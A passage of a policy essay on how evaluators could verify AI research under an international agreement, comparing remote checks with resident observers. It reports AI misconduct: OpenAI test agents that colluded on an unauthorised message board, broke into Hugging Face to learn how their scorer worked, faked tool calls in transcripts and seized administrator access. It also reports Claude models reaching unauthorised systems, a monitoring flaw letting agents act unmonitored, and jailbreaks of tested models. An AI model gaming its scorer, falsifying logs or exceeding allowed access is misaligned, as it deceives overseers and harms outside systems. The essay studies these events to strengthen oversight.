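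Reviewing the code is easier if the reviewer can compare it with the research plan that the laboratory filed under Scher's pre-registration scheme. The reviewer could then flag a modified copy of the model or a dataset that the plan didn't list, without having to decide whether either was dangerous. Research rarely goes to plan, so the laboratory would need a way to amend it. The evaluator could require the laboratory to file each amendment before the run it covers, and could look more closely at a project that kept amending its plan. Reviews of medical trials and of research on human subjects work on a similar principle. Those reviews are slow, but Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster.

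Chips can also be used for forbidden research without training anything. A capable model can work through research ideas and write the code for experiments, and in the chips' records this would look much like answering test questions. Scher proposes running classifiers over the prompts, tool calls and answers. AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses, and adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifiers covered everything would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests to evade them.

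### METR and the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. Afterwards OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail what outsiders could and could not learn from a laboratory's logs.

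They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, but like a remote evaluator, they could not search OpenAI's systems and saw only the data that OpenAI gave them. They could ask for more, and several times they got it. They ended up with about 1.2 million entries, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a storage area that the agents had turned into a message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

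The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The researchers took no payment, but they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could describe the scope and terms of the work. They stated on the first page that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

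Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

The researchers' check of whether the records were complete is the most useful part for treaty verification. OpenAI had initially given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and found that the transcripts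 held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and, for six more, the probable author. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because some transcripts stopped early and some agents' computing environments had reset, erasing part of the record.

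The first 285 transcripts contained no sign that most of the activity was elsewhere. The investigators discovered this by comparing them with the message board, a separate record of the same events. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's willingness to hand over both records and to supply more when the comparison revealed the gap. A host with something to hide could have refused to provide more records after the first visit.

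The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they experimented with faking parts of them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. All the successful fakes that the researchers found were small and easy to spot. A hash chain would not have prevented the faking, because the false lines were already in the record when the system saved it. The model under test is therefore another possible forger for an evaluator to consider, since it may falsify the log without the host's knowledge.

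The researchers could not verify several things. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign otherwise. OpenAI had replaced the storage system on 6 July and said that this erased the earlier messages. The researchers had to accept its word that they were missing no critical steps from the ten days before the replacement. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that this had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out.

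The researchers also had far too much to read. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the analysis was "very credulous". The researchers saw no specific case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. An evaluator who relied on an AI reviewer supplied by the host would have more reason to worry about unnoticed lies.

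The Indian Express also criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms and limiting the investigation to a single week. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from the week beginning 7 July. The scope excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation, including tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

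OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November but still chose which records they would see, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts. One of them, Apollo Research, will work within OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. A company may reasonably want such exceptions when it invites an assessor, but in an agreement between rival states they would let the host withhold the second record that an evaluator needs to check the first.

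### Honest records of research with another purpose

Even complete and accurate records may leave the purpose of the work unclear. Suppose the biological project's staff compare forty ways of prompting the copy that no longer refuses questions, and keep the best. An honest tester would do this, and so would a team that wanted a more capable model. Both would use the same code and data and write the same log. In both cases, the meter readings would match the log, re-runs would give the same results, and the reviewer would find the experiment in the plan.

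The amount of work may hint at whether the research matches its stated purpose. If a laboratory plans to test whether a model can pass a certain level of danger, and the model passes it in the first week, another three weeks of improving the prompts need some explanation. The laboratory may have a good reason, such as finding out how much more dangerous the model could get. However, a clever host would choose a safety question that required all the experiments it wanted to run anyway.

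AI agents may leave better evidence of purpose than human researchers, who don't record all their reasoning as they work. Wijk and colleagues could partly explain why agents joined the attack because the agents had written out their reasoning, and some had noted that the attack was outside their task. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, evaluators could search their chains of thought for the real aim of an experiment. But written reasoning can be misleading, and a host could also give its agents a cover story.

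Results are even harder to track than motives. A set of graded biology tasks fits on a memory stick, and a researcher can memorize the best prompting method. If another team later uses either one to train a model, the original project's log will still be accurate and complete, and any evidence of that use will be in the other team's records.

Scher would therefore have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for previously unknown methods. A laboratory that made a discovery under cover of safety research would probably want to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors are most likely to be watching large clusters. They would miss a discovery that the laboratory used only on hidden chips. They might also find a discovery too late to tell which project it came from.

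Inspectors could look for diverted data in a similar way. The evaluator could keep hashes of the graded tasks and have a program search for matches in the training data of other declared projects. Rewording each task would defeat this, so the program would also need to recognise close copies. It would also need the data the other team actually used. Researchers have proposed methods for verifying which data went into a model, but Scher considers them not yet ready. He suggests reviewing results before the laboratory publishes them, which would at least stop an exempt project from publishing restricted findings.

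During the METR investigation, OpenAI told the researchers that the main model in the attack was a research model, not intended for production. The agreed scope did not cover whether that model might have contributed to production models indirectly, for instance by generating their training data. An evaluator checking an exempt project would need the right to ask that question and access to the records of any projects that could have used the data.

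## What have governments' remote testing arrangements achieved?

No government yet checks another country's AI research under a treaty. Britain comes closest, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American companies' models before their public release, though it has no authority over those companies. The United States has a smaller testing centre, which has often worked with AISI. Companies have given both substantial access, but in 2026 the American government interrupted AISI's.

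### Two institutes without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). No law obliges companies to give it their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could change this.

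The British government told Parliament in February 2025 that AISI would test open and closed models wherever they came from, and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI can download open models without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed one, and in practice the developer's government can also object.

The American centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British institutes tested o1 together before OpenAI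 released it that December. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which went on doing much the same work.

Testers got deeper access in 2025. Anthropic gave both governments' testers early versions of its classifiers, which filter prompts and answers, before deploying them. It also gave them documents on how its safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close and adjust the next one. The two sides were in touch daily at critical times. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

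The testers learned a lot about the safeguards around the model, but Anthropic does not mention giving them access to activations, gradients or training data. Most of the access it describes falls within the first two levels of Charnock and colleagues' scale.

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

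Classified testing could ease the problem of mutual privacy, because the government can use questions about weapons that it would never send through a public interface. But it works between an American agency and an American company because both are subject to the same secrecy laws, so a foreign evaluator could hardly expect the same arrangement.

### Where did the models run?

NIST did not state in these announcements whose computers ran the models, and neither did Anthropic in its account of the 2025 tests. "Access" could therefore mean a connection to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on a government machine.

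The available evidence suggests that AISI tests developers' models over a remote connection, because Trask and colleagues found developers reluctant to share their weights. A reporter who visited AISI's London offices in May 2026 watched four of its staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The staff were not in the developer's building, but the newspaper withheld the chatbot's name, so it could have been an open model running on the institute's own computers.

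If the weights stayed with the developers, AISI's questions presumably passed through the developers' systems. That matters less when both sides want to fix the same safeguards than when they are rivals.

### What the testers found

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and found a jailbreak, or way past the safeguards, for every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Finding one took testers 40 times as long as it once had, so the companies' defences had improved. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

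Some findings led to changes in the products. In the 2025 tests, government staff built a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests, and disguised the requests so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because a patch for that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

AISI can also work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

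Nearly all of these results show that a danger exists. An evaluator checking a treaty would more often need to show that something is absent, and AISI's successes give much less reassurance that remote testing can do that.

Companies do not have to act on the findings. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, one member claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and did not dispute the rest, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not take up his call to give the institute a legal power to delay launches. Under an agreement, an evaluator's findings would need to have some consequence, such as the loss of the exemption.

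The American results are harder to judge. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September.

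CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

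Some of the centre's work is still reported publicly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale keeps the questions from developers so that no model can be trained on them.

CAISSI's recent history makes it unattractive for a rival government to accept the agency's word that an American project is honest, even though doing so would spare the host any foreign visitors. CAISSI is an agency of the host state, may report to the president's staff, and does not publish its results.

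### The interruptions of 2026

The British institute faced several interruptions in 2026, the first from the American government. An executive order in early June set out a voluntary preview of certain advanced models for the US government, ahead of any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models the preview covers. Ten days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

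Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general use, had been on the market for three days when Lutnick issued his order. He acted under export controls, citing national security, after a disagreement over a jailbreak. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it would have been difficult to separate Americans from everyone else.

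AISI had already tested the two models before their release, so the order came too late to stop that work. But the wording that RUSI quotes contains no exemption for an allied government's testers. The order would presumably also have shut out a foreign observer sitting in Anthropic's offices. In the Lords debate, one member said Anthropic had received less than 90 minutes' notice. Asked about the order, the minister said it was not for her to discuss American export decisions.

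Anthropic itself caused the next interruption when it halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, though it later resumed them. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A laboratory has good reason to stop a test if the model might break into outside computers, but a laboratory with something to hide could give the same reason. An agreement could let the host stop a dangerous test at once but require it to preserve the model and the logs, so that the evaluator could resume later without losing anything.

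Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and no organisation outside the United States had access to it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. It was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so access at this stage still varied by company.

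The restriction widened later that month. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

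The United States asked only to go first, which was reasonable from its point of view. A model that can find flaws in software may find them in government systems, and a state will want to fix its own before showing the model to anyone else. But a foreign evaluator who must wait for the host state's review loses control of the timing, and the host learns what the model can reveal before deciding whether to share it.

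On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name every model and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

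NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. No court or treaty body was involved. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

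Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at least 40 days if AISI had no access before the reversal.

Even a 17-day loss of access would cover more than half of the biological project. The laboratory could do its forbidden work and delete the results before the connection came back. Nightly hashes of the logs would help only if the host kept sending them. An agreement could suspend the exemption whenever access lapsed, so that the chips had to stop until access was restored. The host would then lose research time by cutting the connection, whereas in 2026 the United States risked some diplomatic goodwill but no research time.

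Outsiders may not notice a lapse. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). De Zoete's letter and the press made the September restrictions public. Parties to an agreement would need a shared record of every access request and refusal, because an undisclosed refusal would otherwise look the same as an undisclosed inspection.

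American policy has since moved towards private auditors. In September several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI says its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of these commitments or agreements gives a foreign government the right to test a model.

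### The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union can require AI companies to provide access that Britain has to request. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the EU's AI Office require information and documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Article 92 provides for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Neither Anthropic nor AISI mentions source code in describing the 2025 tests. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

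RUSI contrasts this with the American executive order, whose threshold is classified. The European power rests on a published law, so a company can read in advance what officials may ask for. The European approach would be a useful model for a treaty, because an evaluator refused by a host has a stronger case if everyone can read the evaluator's rights.

The power has been enforceable only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. Its effect will depend partly on how companies respond to compulsion. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They have given more access to AISI, which cannot punish them. A treaty evaluator would be more like the AI Office, since its findings could end an exemption or lead to sanctions. Anthropic's openness with government testers in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to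 how a laboratory would treat a treaty evaluator.

A legal right is also less useful if another government forbids the company to honour it. If the US government repeated the June order while the AI Office was demanding access to the same model, the company would have to disobey one of them. The EU could fine the company or restrict its sales in Europe, but the United States has jurisdiction over the company's staff and headquarters and would probably prevail.

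The Act would in any case give the AI Office little power to examine exempt research. Its rules apply when a company offers a model in the European market, and Article 2 excludes models that developers make and use solely for scientific research. In the biological project, the AI Office could examine the original model if it was on sale in Europe. The two modified copies, which are the dangerous ones, would probably be excluded because the laboratory made them only for its research.

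### Testing a model's risks and checking a laboratory's honesty

AISI's staff would be well qualified to examine the biological project's models and might well find dangers that the laboratory had missed. But they would have to check the laboratory's claims about its chips and by-products against its records.

The institute has had little opportunity to develop those checks. It receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star. Anthropic describes sharing records about its safeguards but mentions none about how it used its chips. Neither NIST nor Anthropic mentions any check that the company later used the same version the testers examined.

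Such a check may not have seemed necessary, because the companies had a reason to be honest. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, said that companies try to fix the flaws his staff find and then report back. A company that gave him the wrong model would have wasted its own time, since the flaws in its real product would have remained. But under an agreement that restricted AI development, a host hiding its progress would benefit from giving evaluators the wrong model. Years of successful testing between willing partners provide almost no evidence of how often an evaluator would catch this.

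Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker on AI safety because it is not one of the two AI superpowers, and they mention calls for it to invest in verification. It has some of the tools, including Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. If two rival governments used it, each could at least read the other's evaluation logs without converting them from an unfamiliar format.

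China might reasonably doubt Britain's neutrality as a broker, because Britain's access to American models depends on the White House. China would also need Britain to request new kinds of access from American laboratories. For the biological project, these would include records of what a thousand chips did each night for a month, and the right to compare those records with the logs.

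## What does an observer in the building learn that a remote evaluator does not?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China each send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could work beside the staff, walk through the data centres and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and compute data, and would see the compute records every day. The commentary calls this whole-lab inspection.

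AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could already check compliance with an agreement to slow AI development. Sceptics think such an agreement must wait for tools that can check compliance without exposing secrets and can withstand tampering by a state, but AI Frontiers says laboratories already keep most of the evidence. By its account, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments and of the jobs that staff send to the chips. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether any are forbidden research. AI systems could read the rest and flag anything suspicious.

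The commentary also suggests a rule that would let a laboratory continue safety research, such as training models to resist attacks, as long as the work did not make the models much more capable. The biological project would break this rule because its staff deliberately train one copy to be better at biology. Its inspectors would also need the research plan and the right to ask why a job departed from it.

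According to AI Frontiers, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. That is plausible for a run that occupies a thousand chips for weeks, but much less so for the small experiments Barnett counted, some of which the project's chips would finish in less than an hour.

### What needs a person in the room

Much of whole-lab inspection can be done remotely. Messages, work logs, code and compute data are all files, and AI Frontiers expects companies to open them by granting read-only permissions. A company could grant the same permissions to an evaluator in another country.

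People say things in conversation that they never write down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that employees help outside researchers notice what they are missing. A remote evaluator can interview staff by video. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for demanding such interviews, since, as Scher notes, it gives inspectors an explicit right to interview people who work at a facility. But the evaluator has to know whom to ask for, and the host knows about the interview in advance. A resident observer on the biological project could turn to the engineer at the next desk and ask why a job was running at three in the morning.

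A host that had planned its deception would have warned that engineer. It might also insist on listening in, since Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee interviews to guard against misconduct. Unscheduled questions probably work best when only a few people in the laboratory know about the forbidden work and the others have no reason to be careful.

What employees say can also be wrong. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff had voted in informal Slack polls on how much the latest model sped up their work, with answers as high as 12 times. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the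 same factor. An evaluator would do well to treat office talk as weak evidence too, and use it to decide which records to look at.

The clearest advantage of an observer in the building is the chance to find undeclared machines. Eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, fit in a single server. If the laboratory put that server in a storeroom with an unmetered power supply, it would not appear in any of the records that a remote evaluator reads, but an inspector who could open the storeroom would find it. A resident would not see the server if the laboratory put it in a different building, which it could do just as easily, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size worldwide. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that visible projects declare,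 and by checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks should expose a large data centre but probably not a single server.

Sensors also have to be checked in person. A power meter can give accurate readings for the wrong cable, so someone has to confirm that it is attached to the one that feeds the declared chips. A camera could show an empty corridor while people carry equipment through the next one. In the biological project, the work would be divided between remote checks and visits roughly as follows.

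| What the evaluator wants to find out | From a distance | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the three versions perform as declared | Tests through an interface or enclave | Little more |
| Whether the log matches the chips' activity | Meter readings, nightly hashes, re-runs | Confirmation that the meters are genuine and in the right place |
| Whether there are chips that nobody declared | Weak hints from electricity use | A direct search of any room the inspector may enter |
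| Why a job departed from the plan | Written questions and arranged interviews | Questions without notice to whoever is there |
| Whether another team took the graded tasks | Searches of that team's data, if the host allows them | Remarks that suggest where to search |

### Auditors in selected laboratories

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would use residents more sparingly than whole-lab inspection does. *Article IX*, the treaty's rules for checking research, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency keep embedded auditors in "selected high-risk organizations", such as former AI research organisations and projects that are difficult to tell from restricted research. The biological project would qualify because it is difficult to tell from restricted research, and its laboratory would probably qualify as a former AI research organisation. The agency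 could also interview researchers and keep track of where they work. It would report its findings to an executive council and would have to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

Scher ranks twelve mechanisms for monitoring declared organisations by priority, after informally weighing their costs against their benefits. Full-time human auditors come second, after AI review of code. Recordkeeping with disclosure on request, which he considers easier to introduce but weaker as evidence, comes tenth.

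The two schemes differ in more than location, so this ranking does not settle the argument in favour of presence. The auditors are in the building and can look around. In the recordkeeping scheme, inspectors are elsewhere and receive only the records they request, so they have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it. METR's investigators had the same difficulty with OpenAI's logs in August, when they were in OpenAI's offices but could not search its systems. An evaluator abroad who could search the systems would have been better placed than they were, so the restriction on searching seems to weaken the evidence more than the distance does.

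Another of Scher's mechanisms is monitoring software on researchers' work devices, overseen by inspectors. He ranks it third, just below the auditors. The agreement could also make evasion harder by requiring researchers to work in secure rooms without personal phones or computers, and by requiring records of who enters and leaves. A remote evaluator would then miss less, because less would go unrecorded. The staff could still talk to each other, and someone would still have to inspect the rooms.

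Scher's longest-running precedent for full-time auditors is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have observed daily operations and checked compliance at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They work for a domestic regulator with legal authority over the plants, so their experience is a poor guide to how a host would treat a rival's inspectors. An inspector also learns more by walking around a power plant, where a leaking valve is visible, than by walking around a laboratory where the work happens on screens.

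### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the two leading American laboratories promised something close to resident observers, though from private organisations in the United States or an allied country. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before release, by which time some of the worst risks may already have arisen during the company's own use of it. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. A test of the finished model cannot show either of these.

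Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company on 12 September to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages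 its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic nonetheless tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture would matter a great deal for checking exempt research, because some of the most valuable innovations in Barnett's study, including the transformer, were changes to a model's architecture. An observer in the building who had a company laptop but could not see the architecture might not recognise a forbidden experiment nearby.

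OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. ITPro quotes the company as offering assessors checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's part in the programme. Apollo's team of six will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

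The team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees, Mowshowitz recounts, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI by keeping office gossip from being published, but in an agreement between rivals it would let the host block publication of evidence that only a resident could have gathered. With access only to approved contacts and selected records, six people in OpenAI's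 offices may learn little more than they would from home with the same permissions.

### What the first insiders found

A trial at OpenAI had already shown that evaluators with inside access can find serious problems. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

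Both researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI had someone accompany them. These conditions mainly protected OpenAI. The researchers had access to code, documentation and staff. They could have read the code and documentation just as well on a screen elsewhere, so being in the building would have helped mostly in their conversations with staff.

METR's study of Anthropic is a more direct test of whether outsiders can correct a laboratory's account of its own progress. During the study, which lasted about 11 weeks, METR used internal data about training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae.

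METR also compared the company's public August risk report with a private version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator checking whether a host had hidden its progress would hope to reach this kind of finding.

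Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The finding depended on private data, interviews and nearly three months of work. Infobae notes that METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the assessment, so a shorter visit might have led to a different conclusion. None of this clearly required a resident observer, although a remote evaluator would have needed unusually broad access.

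Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. A resident observer under a treaty could similarly see convincing evidence that is not allowed to leave the building. The observer's government would then have to rely on one person's judgement about a rival, which it may be unwilling to do when deciding whether to end the agreement.

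### What an evaluator gains by staying away

An observer who works eight hours on each of 22 weekdays is present for 176 of the biological project's 720 hours, and would be absent on the two nights when the chips did something else. Keeping one observer awake in the building at all times takes at least five people working forty-hour weeks, and one observer cannot watch every room. Meters and nightly hashes cover all 720 hours if they work and the host keeps the connection open.

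A team of observers in the building can also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. He sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but a rough calculation supports his view. If the laboratory changed 2,000 files of code in a month and a reader spent twenty minutes on each, the reading would take 667 hours, or nearly a month's work for four people.

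A remote team can be larger and more varied than a resident one. The biological project needs someone who understands pathogens, someone who can inspect a model's activations, a statistician and an expert on chips, and each might have only three or four days of work. Few would move to a foreign country for that. Working remotely, they could also check several laboratories' projects in the same week.

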